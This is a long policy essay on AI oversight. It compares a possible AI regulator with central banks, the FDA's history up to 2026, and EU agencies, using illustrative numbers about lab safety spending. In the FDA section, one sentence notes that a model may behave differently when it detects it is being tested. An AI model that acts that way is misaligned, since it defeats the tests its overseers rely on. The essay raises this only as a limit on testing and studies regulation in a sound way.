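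In July 2021, early in the inflation of 2021 to 2023, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, asked the Bank of England to explain in more detail why it expected rising inflation to be brief (House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, *Bank of England must spell out the risks of quantitative easing*, 2021). Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in 2022. Bloomberg's *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation ‘Errors’* reported that the committee, whose members included a former governor of the Bank, later blamed a string of errors. The Bank denied having been too slow. In a notice about its findings, *Reforms needed to improve the Bank of England’s performance and accountability*, the committee warned of a "democratic deficit", because the Bank's responsibilities had grown much faster than Parliament's scrutiny of them.

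It is hard to say how much of that inflation was the fault of independent central banks. The study of 37 advanced economies attributes the 2022 surge mainly to countries' reliance on imports from Russia, probably gas, combined with rapid growth after the pandemic. Rogoff, by contrast, argues in *Central Banks’ New-Old Inflationary Bias* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024) that most central banks are less independent than people believe, and that calling the episode a forecasting error wrongly assumes they are free from politics.

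If the banks simply misjudged the economy, the theory does not justify their mistakes. Insulation protects an official from temptation, but it does not improve her forecasts, and it makes her harder to replace if they are bad. An AI regulator working with immature tests would probably make similar mistakes often.

Central bank independence may also change what politicians do in other policy areas. Aklin and Kern (2020), in *The Side Effects of Central Bank Independence*, found that governments that can no longer win votes by cutting interest rates tend to deregulate finance instead, because easier credit produces a similar feeling of prosperity. Acemoglu and colleagues call this kind of substitution a seesaw effect. They found some evidence that government spending rose where central bank reform had brought inflation down, as it did in Colombia and Argentina after 1991.

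*Does Central Bank Independence Increase Inequality?* (Aklin, Kern and Negre, 2021) examines how central bank independence affected incomes in up to 121 countries between 1980 and 2013. When a country's independence score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between countries, the richest tenth's share of national income rose by more than one percentage point and the poorest tenth's share fell by 0.3 points. The paper proposes that independence leads governments to deregulate finance, which helps people who own assets; to weaken protections for workers, in order to keep unemployment down; and to spend less on welfare, because the central bank will no longer help pay for it.

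The size of the effect is uncertain, because globalisation and new technology were also raising inequality in those decades, and many governments adopted central bank independence alongside other market reforms. Aklin and colleagues say that independence changes politicians' incentives and does not directly cause inequality. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would apply to AI. A government that could not approve an unsafe model might help its developer with cheap electricity, public contracts or protection from lawsuits, and some of that help could undo the regulator's work.

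### An AI version of the model

An AI lab deciding how much to spend on safety is like someone deciding whether to build on the flood plain, because it has to guess what the government will do once the model exists. The following numbers, in billions of dollars, are invented for illustration.

A new model is worth 10 to the country, of which 5 is profit for the lab. Making it safe costs the lab 2, and the lab must do this work during training. If the lab skips it, releasing the model causes expected harm of 7, all of it to other people.

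Suppose the lab has skipped the safety work and submitted the finished model for approval. Blocking the model gains the country nothing, while releasing it gains 10 − 7 = 3, so a government that cares about the public approves it. The lab can predict this. It makes 5 if it skips the safety work and 3 if it does the work, so it skips it, and the country gets 3. Now suppose the lab is certain that the government would block an unsafe model. It would then make 3 by doing the work and nothing by skipping it, so it does the work. The regulator never has to block anything, and the country gets 10 − 2 = 8.

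The equivalent of Rogoff's strict central banker is a regulator who counts harm at one and a half times its real size. She counts a real harm of 7 as 10.5, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so she blocks the release. If the lab knows that nobody can overrule her, it will do the safety work. The core of the analogy therefore holds, because the lab moves first, the government is then tempted to give way, and an official with different priorities can remove that temptation.

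But in the same example, time inconsistency is a problem only when the expected harm is between 2 and 10, which is enough to justify the safety work but too little to justify discarding a finished product. If the expected harm is 12 instead of 7, any government that counts it properly will block the model, even without an insulated agency. The catastrophes that most worry supporters of such an agency fall outside the range where time inconsistency is a problem.

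For those, the case depends on politicians undercounting the harm. A president who noticed only half of the 12 would see a net gain of 4 and approve the release. That is plausible enough, given how little voters reward disaster preparation and how willing Nixon was to risk inflation to win an election. But undercounting is bad judgement, and a more public-spirited politician would not do it.

Shocks also limit the argument, because safety work can fail despite a lab's best efforts, and a regulator committed to blocking unsafe models would then block one that was, on balance, worth having. If the work succeeds four times in five, the country can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, twice what it gets without the commitment. If it succeeds only half the time, the country can expect 3, the same as without the commitment. Methods for making the most capable models safe are imperfect and experts dispute the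 tests, so it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

A threat to block models also has to depend on whether the lab has done the work. Suppose a government blocks one model in three for reasons unrelated to safety. Every lab's expected profit falls, but no lab can improve its chances of approval by spending the 2, so none does. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic might have begun to build a reputation in Barro and Gordon's sense, but without a published standard, it gave other labs little reason to spend the 2.

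Liability could also put pressure on the lab. If the lab expected to pay more than 2 of the 7 in damages, it would do the safety work without a regulator. Liability cannot do this for harms so large that they would bankrupt the company, so a body that acts before release has a clearer advantage in those cases.

An AI regulator would also have a harder job than a central bank because it would oversee a handful of companies that know more about their models than it does and can lobby its supervisors, whereas a central bank deals with millions of workers and firms, none of which can change its policy alone. A lab might deliberately skip the safety work, expecting that once its product is finished and popular, the regulator will have little choice but to allow it.

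### Measurement and feedback

Statisticians publish inflation figures every month. Anyone can compare them with the target, and if a central bank misses it, the governor has to explain why. Carolyn Wilkins (2026), who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, contrasts this in *Central Bank Independence* with the other main job of many central banks, preventing financial crises. She describes the goals of that job as multiple and probabilistic. Success often means that something did not happen, and weaknesses can take years to emerge.

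AI safety is much more like preventing financial crises than like controlling inflation. Crisis prevention also has a time-inconsistency problem, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank regulation as one of its main examples. But there is less evidence that independence solves the problem in this area. Regulators in many countries have been slower to tighten limits on mortgage lending before elections, and central banks seem to have been little better than other bodies at resisting this tendency. The impressive figures from monetary policy are therefore rather weak evidence about AI.

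Rare disasters also give a regulator very little feedback. Suppose an AI regulator is so lax that there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year. It would still have about a 36 per cent chance of going twenty years without one, which is longer than most of its members would serve. Neither the public nor the regulator could easily distinguish that clean record from the result of good work. Excessive strictness is even harder to detect, because nobody can observe whether a model that was never released would have done any harm, whereas a central bank that is too strict can see unemployment rise.

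The analogy between AI oversight and monetary policy fails on measurement and feedback, the features that make it tolerable to leave interest rates to unelected officials. Voters can see roughly how well a central bank is doing, even if they cannot dismiss its governor.

### Reversibility

Central bankers meet every few weeks and can reverse a mistaken interest rate decision at the next meeting, although its effects on prices and jobs last longer. Some AI decisions can also be reversed. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, and a regulator that delays a release can approve it a month later. But once a developer releases a model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

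This difference strengthens the case for commitment. The governments in Barro and Gordon's model could earn trust over time, because breaking a promise led to only a bad year or so. A government that becomes strict only after a catastrophic release is too late to prevent the harm. That gives governments more reason to decide in advance who can stop a release, and gives that person more reason to lean towards caution when the release would be permanent and the delay short.

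Irreversibility also makes an insulated body's mistakes more serious. If its members wrongly approve the release of a downloadable model, neither they nor a newly elected government can undo it. This supports having a credible threat to block such releases, but it doesn't justify letting experts approve them on their own.

### Who bears the losses

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pointed out that Kydland and Prescott's examples all treat citizens as identical. In that case, everyone gains if the government commits to a policy in advance. Real central banks affect how wealth is distributed, and the theory looks less neutral once it accounts for this. In *Should Central Banks Have an Inequality Objective?*, Chang added differences in wealth to a standard model and found that society should choose a central banker less egalitarian than itself, since people with more cash and bonds have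 more to lose from inflation.

In the AI illustration, the strict regulator raises the country's total from 3 to 8. The lab's profit falls from 5 to 3, while everyone else moves from a loss of 2 to a gain of 5. If the real world were like this, the regulator would be easy to defend, because the only loser would be a company whose plans would have left others worse off.

But safety work also takes time, and the delay may harm patients waiting for new medicines and help workers whose jobs the model threatens. A regulator that tried to balance these interests would be choosing between groups, much as central banks did with quantitative easing, and Majone's argument for delegation would no longer apply.

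In the worked example, giving in to the temptation to inflate gains the country nothing, because the public expects it. When a government gives way to an AI lab, however, people get a useful product, worth 3 in the illustration even after subtracting the harm. Opponents of a strict AI regulator would therefore often be asking for a real benefit, whereas opponents of a strict central bank are asking for jobs that inflation cannot deliver for long.

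### Who sets the goal

Debelle and Fischer concluded that a country should not leave the trade-off between inflation and recession to a bank isolated from politics. They wanted elected governments to give banks a clear mandate, and banks to answer for how they carried it out. An inflation target makes this fairly easy, because the government can choose a figure such as 2 per cent and leave the bank to set the interest rate.

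No legislature can give an AI regulator an equally simple instruction. A legislature could set a maximum chance of catastrophe, but no test can yet show whether a model stays below it. A general order to prevent "unreasonable risk" would in effect give the regulator goal independence, which hardly anyone has proposed openly. The most practical course is to list specific dangers in the statute, such as serious help in making biological weapons, and let the regulator choose the tests, though someone would still have to decide how much help counts as serious.

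Even with a clear goal, central banks have had trouble limiting themselves to choosing how to meet it. The Bank of England's inflation target did not settle who should gain from its bond purchases, and the Lords committee wanted the Treasury to narrow the Bank's remit. An AI regulator would start with a vaguer goal and tools that no one has used for long. It could reasonably claim a central bank's independence in testing models and reporting the results, where political pressure would only make the findings worse. The central bank record gives much less support for letting it decide how much risk the public should accept.

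## Whether expert regulators keep public consent: the record of medicines regulation

Medicines regulators decide how much risk the public should accept, a decision few people would leave to a central bank. They make it before a product goes on sale, as officials would under several of the AI bills in Congress. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked this way since 1938. Its power to keep products from people who want them has provoked repeated revolts, but until 2025 the agency kept most of that power.

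### How the FDA came to control the market

A company with a new drug needs the FDA's permission twice, first to test it on people and later to sell it. In between, the company usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to look for dangerous side effects, then tries it on a few hundred patients. Finally it runs large trials that compare people taking the drug with similar people taking a placebo or an older treatment. FDA staff reanalyse the data and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. This system, called pre-market approval, requires the company to show that its product is safe and works before it can earn anything from it, whereas most consumer law requires the government to show that a product is harmful before it can act.

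Congress granted this power in two steps. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested liquid form of a new drug for infections, in a solvent chemically related to antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. A bill to replace the weak 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years, and by the FDA's account the public outcry led Congress to pass it. The 1938 Act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, or 180 if it extended the review, and if it missed the deadline the company could sell the drug.

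The FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, reports 13,000 applications under this system by 1962. One was for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and was assigned to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the safety data were poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. By the time the manufacturer withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe.

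Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and on how little evidence there was that many drugs worked. Thalidomide put the law "in play", FDA official Robert Temple recalled in the agency's account of its first hundred years. The amendments of October 1962 required companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety, tightened control over trials and ended approval by default. The FDA later had outside scientists review some 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone, and many turned out not to work.

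Automatic approval after a deadline is one way to stop an AI regulator from stalling, but thalidomide shows its weakness. The drug stayed off the American market largely because one reviewer was willing to keep restarting the review period.

### Independence without legal protection

The FDA lacks the job protection that formally insulates some agencies. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and its commissioner has always been removable at will by the President or by a cabinet secretary who answers to the President. Even so, for most of the agency's history presidents rarely interfered with decisions about individual drugs. This informal independence might still be possible for an American AI agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

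The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and Power*, argued that the FDA's reputation was the primary source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. A president who overruled the agency's reviewers risked being blamed for the next drug disaster like thalidomide, and a company that fought them would soon have to submit another application to them. Carpenter said in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that ordinary people supported the agency because they believed it had kept them safe. *Regulating by Repute*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, treats concern for reputation as a reason to trust regulation despite the risk of capture, because officials who value their standing with scientists and the public could lose it by giving industry what it wants.

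Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* praised Carpenter's history but found it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* read the same history as one of officials entrenching and extending their own power. Carpenter's theory of reputation is also hard to test, because the main sign that an agency has a strong reputation is that politicians defer to it, and that deference is what the reputation is supposed to explain.

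Concern for its reputation also gives the FDA an incentive to delay, as critics say of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because patients who die waiting for a drug may never have heard of the drug. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments. The decline had started earlier and also occurred in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

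### From laetrile to the right to try

In the 1970s thousands of cancer patients wanted laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels that the FDA had never approved. Their most effective organisers came from a committee for "freedom of choice" in cancer therapy, which had ties to the John Birch Society, a far-right group. They argued that a dying person should not need the government's permission to try a treatment. More than twenty states legalised laetrile, but federal law still barred companies from shipping it across state lines, and in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) the Supreme Court unanimously refused to exempt the terminally ill. The National Cancer Institute then sponsored a study of 178 patients, published in 1982, which found no meaningful benefit. Several patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning. The movement faded, and the FDA's powers did not change.

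The saccharin revolt was broader and more successful. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours. It had little choice, since a 1958 law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Diabetics, dieters and the makers of diet drinks complained to Congress in large numbers. By November Congress had suspended the ban for eighteen months and required a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the suspension until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, but it left the agency's general authority alone. Scientists later concluded that the rat tumours did not indicate a danger to people.

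AIDS activists changed much more. In the 1980s most people with AIDS died within a couple of years of diagnosis, while testing and approving a drug could take most of a decade. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested more than 170 of them. They wanted access to experimental drugs outside trials, an end to trials that gave dying people placebos, and a say in how researchers designed studies.

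The FDA gave them much of this. Later that month it issued faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases, which a deregulation task force under Vice President George Bush had already requested. A "parallel track" let patients who could not join a trial take a promising drug while the trial continued. From 1992 the agency could approve a drug for improving a laboratory measure, such as a count of immune cells, as long as the company later confirmed that the drug helped patients. Some activists learned enough about statistics to join research committees. In 1994 one group, the Treatment Action Group, wanted better evidence on a new HIV drug and asked the FDA not to approve it early.

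These concessions had drawbacks. In 1992 Congress also let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and review times fell sharply. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that by 2022 the fees funded 65 per cent of the FDA's work. It warns that the agency negotiates with industry over how to spend the money and must report to companies on whether it met its deadlines. Faster approval also weakened the standard of evidence. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked.

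Campaigners for a "right to try" wanted seriously ill patients to be able to take unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, even though the agency was already granting about 99 per cent of their requests by 2018. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote a model law that about forty states adopted, and Trump signed a federal version in May 2018. The federal law covers people with life-threatening illnesses and drugs that have passed a first safety trial, and it requires the manufacturer's agreement. Few patients have used it, partly because manufacturers often refuse. Ron Johnson, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, said that it was meant to "diminish the FDA's power over people's lives". The campaign was therefore closer to a backlash than the AIDS protests were, because the leaders of those protests mostly wanted the agency to use its power differently.

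### COVID-19

Another dispute over access began early in the pandemic, when Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June, when trials showed no benefit. In August Trump accused a "deep state" at the agency of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the November election. FDA officials then asked vaccine companies for at least two months of safety data, which ruled out authorisation before the vote. The White House at first blocked this guidance but gave way after the FDA published the terms anyway. The companies had publicly promised not to seek authorisation early, which Carpenter's theory predicts quite well, since a vaccine approved for political reasons would have been worth much less to them.

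In 2021 governments and employers began to require vaccination against COVID-19, and many people raised a new complaint, that they were being forced to take a product the FDA had approved. The agency's approval made the mandates easier to justify, although it had not imposed them. Some objectors also wanted ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that the FDA told people not to take for COVID-19. Several states later let pharmacists sell it without a prescription.

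Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist and lawyer, petitioned the FDA in May 2021 to revoke its authorisation of the COVID-19 vaccines. The agency refused. In 2024 he ran for president, then dropped out and endorsed Trump. Shortly before the election, he told FDA staff who were part of what he called a corrupt system to "pack your bags". In February 2025 the Senate confirmed him as health secretary, which put him in charge of the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency that recommends vaccines.

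### The health agencies under Kennedy

Within weeks the department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, and the agency's senior vaccine official, Peter Marks, resigned under pressure. In August 2025 the administration dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. She testified that Kennedy wanted her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he denied.

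The FDA's leadership has also been unstable. Its vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, left in March 2026 (Rozansky 2026, *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*), and Commissioner Marty Makary followed in May after a string of scientific disputes, firings and leaks. In November Trump withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination as commissioner because Republican senators were wavering. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper 2026) reported that the acting head, Kyle Diamantas, was resigning effective 4 December. His replacement is Sara Brenner, a physician and former deputy commissioner whom *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim 2026) describes as a vaccine sceptic. Acting heads can typically serve for 210 days, and with Democrats taking over the Senate in January, the agency may have only temporary leaders until 2029.

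ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Brenner told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which the FDA approved the next month with unusual restrictions. It also reports that she helped oversee a programme that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favoured. Kennedy's allies had attacked the FDA for having too much power over what people could take, but once in office they used that power to delay one product and speed up others. In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch worried about a similar danger, that agencies would lose their independence but keep their powers.

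The CDC's vaccine committee has changed even more. Its recommendations affect insurance coverage and determine which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children. Kennedy replaced all its members in June 2025, saying this would restore public confidence. In January 2026 the administration cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. Medical societies sued, and in March a federal judge blocked both the new schedule and the new appointments. Techdirt, a blog strongly critical of Kennedy, attributes the ruling to his failure to follow procedures required by federal law. It also reports that Trump issued an executive order on the schedule in June.

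A new charter that month narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines (IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026). By autumn the committee could not meet, and the department was taking nominations for new members until 31 December. A government lawyer told an appeals court on 6 October that Kennedy was afraid to appoint anyone in case the judge blocked them too (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The judge's order may not last, because one appeals judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on (Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). For now, though, procedural law has done more than any rule on dismissal to slow Kennedy down, but it has also left the country without a working vaccine committee.

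### Did the takeover restore trust?

If political control reduces distrust of experts, these agencies should have become more popular. Gallup regularly asks Americans whether federal agencies are doing an excellent or good job, and *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports the results for September 2026.

| Year | FDA, excellent or good | CDC, excellent or good |
|---|---|---|
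| 2019 | 44% | 64% |
| 2021 | 40% | 40% |
| 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| 2025 | 27% | 31% |
| 2026 | 25% | 26% |

Much of the CDC's loss of approval came during the pandemic, when its approval among Republicans fell from 70 to 16 per cent. Kennedy's takeover won back some of the people who had felt ignored but lost far more of the others. Between 2024 and 2026, approval rose from 19 to 32 per cent among Republicans and fell from 65 to 20 per cent among Democrats.

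People may think an agency is doing a poor job and still take its advice. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) found that 77 per cent of adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2025, about the same as in 2022. A year later only 50 per cent did, and 68 per cent thought that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal recommendations too much. Trust in state and local health agencies fell much less. Surveys disagree about when trust in the federal agencies fell, and KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found large declines from 2020 onwards. None of these polls suggests that replacing the experts made the public as a whole more willing to take the agencies' advice. In July 2026, 56 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in agencies like the CDC and FDA to make recommendations about childhood vaccines,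 according to KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026).

### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has less formal power than the FDA and would be harder for one politician to take over. Its main scientific committee consists mostly of experts nominated by the EU's national regulators. The committee recommends whether to approve a drug, and the European Commission makes the legal decision, nearly always following the recommendation. The Commission proposes an executive director, the EMA's management board appoints them for five years, and both must agree to dismiss them. A health minister who agreed with Kennedy could at most change one country's representatives.

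European governments have defied the European Medicines Agency (EMA) by bypassing it. In early 2021 Hungary authorised Russian and Chinese COVID-19 vaccines that the EMA had not approved, under an emergency provision of EU law. That March more than a dozen governments suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine over rare blood clots, and several kept it from younger people even after the EMA had found that its benefits outweighed its risks. Governments could respond to alarmed voters without attacking the EMA's right to give scientific advice. They also decide which vaccines to recommend and which drugs to pay for, so voters direct some of their anger over access at them.

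The EMA has also conceded less to desperate patients. In 2016, after an intense campaign by families, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, based largely on a study of twelve boys. Its own reviewers had objected, and the EMA refused the drug two years later. The agencies may just have judged weak evidence differently. The EMA may also have avoided political conflict partly because few people know about it, and no hostile majority of EU governments has ever tried to capture it.

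### Why one revolt ended in a takeover

The American revolts differed first in what people wanted. Cancer patients, dieters and people with AIDS wanted products that the FDA was withholding, so the FDA could offer earlier access or Congress could make an exception. Opponents of vaccine mandates wanted to be left alone, and many rejected the agency's account of the facts, so faster procedures could not resolve their complaint.

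Partisanship made compromise harder. Both parties had voted to keep saccharin on the market, and AIDS activists had found unlikely allies among Republican deregulators. By 2021, an official who made a concession on vaccines to one party's voters would probably have angered the other's.

But the decisive difference was probably that the FDA's opponents gained control of appointments. The laetrile movement won over more than twenty state legislatures but never had a sympathetic health secretary. Kennedy became health secretary through a deal between politicians, and most Trump voters had other reasons for their vote. The FDA was not unusually unpopular either. In September 2024, 34 per cent of Americans rated it positively, slightly more than the 32 per cent for the Federal Reserve (Gallup, 2024).

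The FDA's history counts against the argument that insulation causes revolts, because its leaders were removable throughout and people revolted anyway. They did so because the agency refused them products they wanted, or because others made them take products it had approved. Its history also shows that a good reputation doesn't always protect an agency. The FDA's reputation was enough in October 2020, when interfering with a vaccine looked dangerous for the White House. It was not enough in 2025, when the new health secretary owed much of his following to his attacks on federal health agencies' vaccine decisions.

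### An FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed applying the FDA's method to frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider requiring approval before release, once they have taken several preparatory steps. Carpenter has been more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and those harms can spread beyond the user.

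The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to its control over marketing, because a company cannot earn money from a drug it cannot market. An AI developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling access to it, so an approval rule that applied only at release would miss any danger from that use. The FDA also requires permission before a drug is tested on people. That may be a better precedent, but an equivalent for AI would put officials inside the development process. The Institute also notes that since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would have to define a new regulator's powers precisely, or companies would challenge them.

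Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, and the FDA approves the drug for a stated use, so researchers can give it to half of a group of patients and compare what happens to the two halves. Even then, they miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of patients.

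The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for AI. If a model gives no dangerous answers in a million test conversations, the true rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a service handling a billion conversations a day would give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Developers also keep changing models after release, by adding tools or retraining them.

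Some parts of the drug-trial method transfer to AI. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to attempt a laboratory task with or without a model's help, and measure how much the model improves their results. Such a trial can show that a model gives useful help to a would-be attacker, but not how many attackers there are or how likely a catastrophe is that has never happened. An AI regulator would therefore have to refuse products on much weaker evidence than the FDA normally has.

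People waiting for an unreleased model mostly do not know what they are missing, so refusing to approve it might anger few besides the developer and its investors. Withdrawing a model already in use would be more like banning saccharin, because businesses would have built products around it and many individuals would miss it. Officials who doubt a model's safety therefore have a political reason, as well as a technical one, to act before release. The hardest opponents to refuse would be patients who believed that a blocked model could speed up a cure. They would have much of the AIDS activists' moral authority, but their claim would be less certain because a model is several steps away from a treatment.

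The parallel track, which worked for people with AIDS by giving them early access to unproven drugs, can be only partly copied for frontier AI. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug mainly risks her own life, but someone with access to a model that can help design a pathogen puts strangers at risk, so a right to try such a model would be indefensible. A regulator could still give vetted hospitals and laboratories early access under supervision. That would meet the strongest demands first and produce evidence about real use.

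An AI agency might also face the vaccine complaint. If employers and schools require people to use approved models, those who dislike AI may blame the agency. The agency could reduce this risk by stating that approval covers only specific dangers and is not a recommendation to use the product, though the FDA's experience suggests that many people would miss the distinction.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, became a national heroine because the drug had been sold in Europe, where everyone could see the harm she had prevented at home. Most AI developers release a model in many countries at once, so if a regulator's refusal kept a model off the market everywhere, people would have no such comparison. If a foreign company then released a similar model and nothing terrible happened, people would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the regulator had been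 too cautious. A disaster abroad would build support for an AI agency as thalidomide did for the FDA, but the harm might also spread to the agency's own country.

An American AI agency built on the FDA's model would therefore have the FDA's legal weakness without the reputation the FDA has built up. The best available substitute is probably to publish the evidence for each decision, including approvals, so that outside scientists can vouch for the agency before it has a record of its own. A short statutory list of specific dangers would also help, provided that testers can demonstrate them, because the President would be more likely to overrule an early refusal that nobody outside the agency could check.

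## Whether technical and political choices can be separated: the record of EU agencies

The FDA decides both how dangerous a drug is and whether its benefits justify the danger. The European Union separates these jobs for pesticides. Scientists at an expert agency assess the danger, and the European Commission and national governments decide whether to accept it. If this division works, a country could let insulated experts test AI models and let politicians decide how much risk to accept.

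### Why the EU created agencies

The EU has more than thirty specialised agencies, most of them founded since 1990 as the single market created a need for common rules on food, medicines, aircraft and banks. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) explained such agencies more by the need for credibility than by a lack of expertise, since governments can hire their own experts. If each country enforces a common pollution rule against its own factories, each has a reason to be lenient and to suspect the others of leniency. Supervision by a European body makes a strict rule more credible.

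In 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. Many Europeans concluded that officials had let farmers' interests influence scientific advice. The 2002 law that created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) therefore made it responsible for assessing risks and left decisions about how to manage them to the Commission and national governments. Like the European Medicines Agency, EFSA gives an opinion and the Commission makes the legal decision.

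### The Meroni doctrine

This modest role also fits an old legal limit on EU agencies, which comes from a 1950s dispute about scrap metal. The High Authority, the Commission's predecessor, had let two private bodies run a fund that evened out the prices of imported and domestic scrap. Two Italian steel companies called Meroni objected when the High Authority ordered them to pay into the fund without properly explaining how it had calculated the amount. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, found from the case files that the companies had complained mainly of discrimination and missing information. The judges themselves raised the larger issue of the balance of power between European institutions.

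In 1958 the Court of Justice annulled the orders. It held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because judges can check their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the delegate would in effect be making economic policy. In *Romano* (1981) the Court added that such bodies could not adopt acts with the force of law.

Lawmakers found ways around the Meroni doctrine. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) describes how the EU's financial agencies draft technical standards that the Commission adopts with little room to change them. Agencies also issue guidelines that are formally voluntary, but anyone who departs from them may have to explain why in public.

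The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed the doctrine itself in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to ban short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own and profit if the price falls. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much political discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) recounts that the Court's adviser had described the danger of agencies becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". The judges nevertheless upheld ESMA's power because the law restricted it closely. According to the Court's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), ESMA may act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that has cross-border implications, and only if national regulators have not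 dealt with it adequately. It must also consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months.

One of the conditions requires more than technical knowledge. ESMA must make sure that a ban does not harm market efficiency out of proportion to its benefits. Economists can estimate the harm and the benefits, but deciding whether the harm is disproportionate requires a judgement about how much each matters. The Court in effect let an agency make such judgements when the legislature has said what to weigh and judges can review the result.

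A later case tested the distinction between technical and political decisions more directly. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, sold Banco Popular of Spain to a rival for one euro, wiping out its shareholders. The Commission approved the sale within an hour. A lower court reasoned that the agency had made the technical choices and the Commission the discretionary ones. In 2024 the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the discretionary aspects were "inextricably linked to the more technical aspects". The judges were deciding only which of the two decisions investors could challenge, so the ruling is narrower than it sounds. It still complicates any attempt to make an AI agency lawful by calling all its powers technical. Simoncini would drop the distinction and accept an agency's discretion wherever the legislature has made the main policy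 choices.

### Efficiency and redistribution

Majone wanted independent regulators to pursue efficiency by correcting market failures, and elected politicians to handle redistribution. By efficiency he meant Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. He thought elections would do more harm than good in regulation, because a majority could bend the rules to serve its short-term interests, harming a minority and even its own long-term interests.

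The political scientists Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept this principle but think little of what the EU does fits it. They place policies on a continuum from technical to redistributive. Product standards and food safety are near the technical end, followed by interest rates and competition policy. Most single-market rules are closer to the redistributive end, because opening a market hurts previously protected firms, and spending on farmers or poor regions is plainly redistributive. Independent agencies do make distributive choices. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, give the example of regulators that set prices for energy and communications companies.

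Even a policy that benefits everyone can involve a political choice, because there are many ways to promote efficiency, as Bennett (2020) argues in *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*. Suppose one pesticide rule would bring farmers a gain of 8 and their neighbours 2, while another would bring farmers 3 and neighbours 7. Both rules leave everyone better off than no rule, and both produce a total gain of 10. Neither rule is more efficient, so whoever picks one decides how to share the gain.

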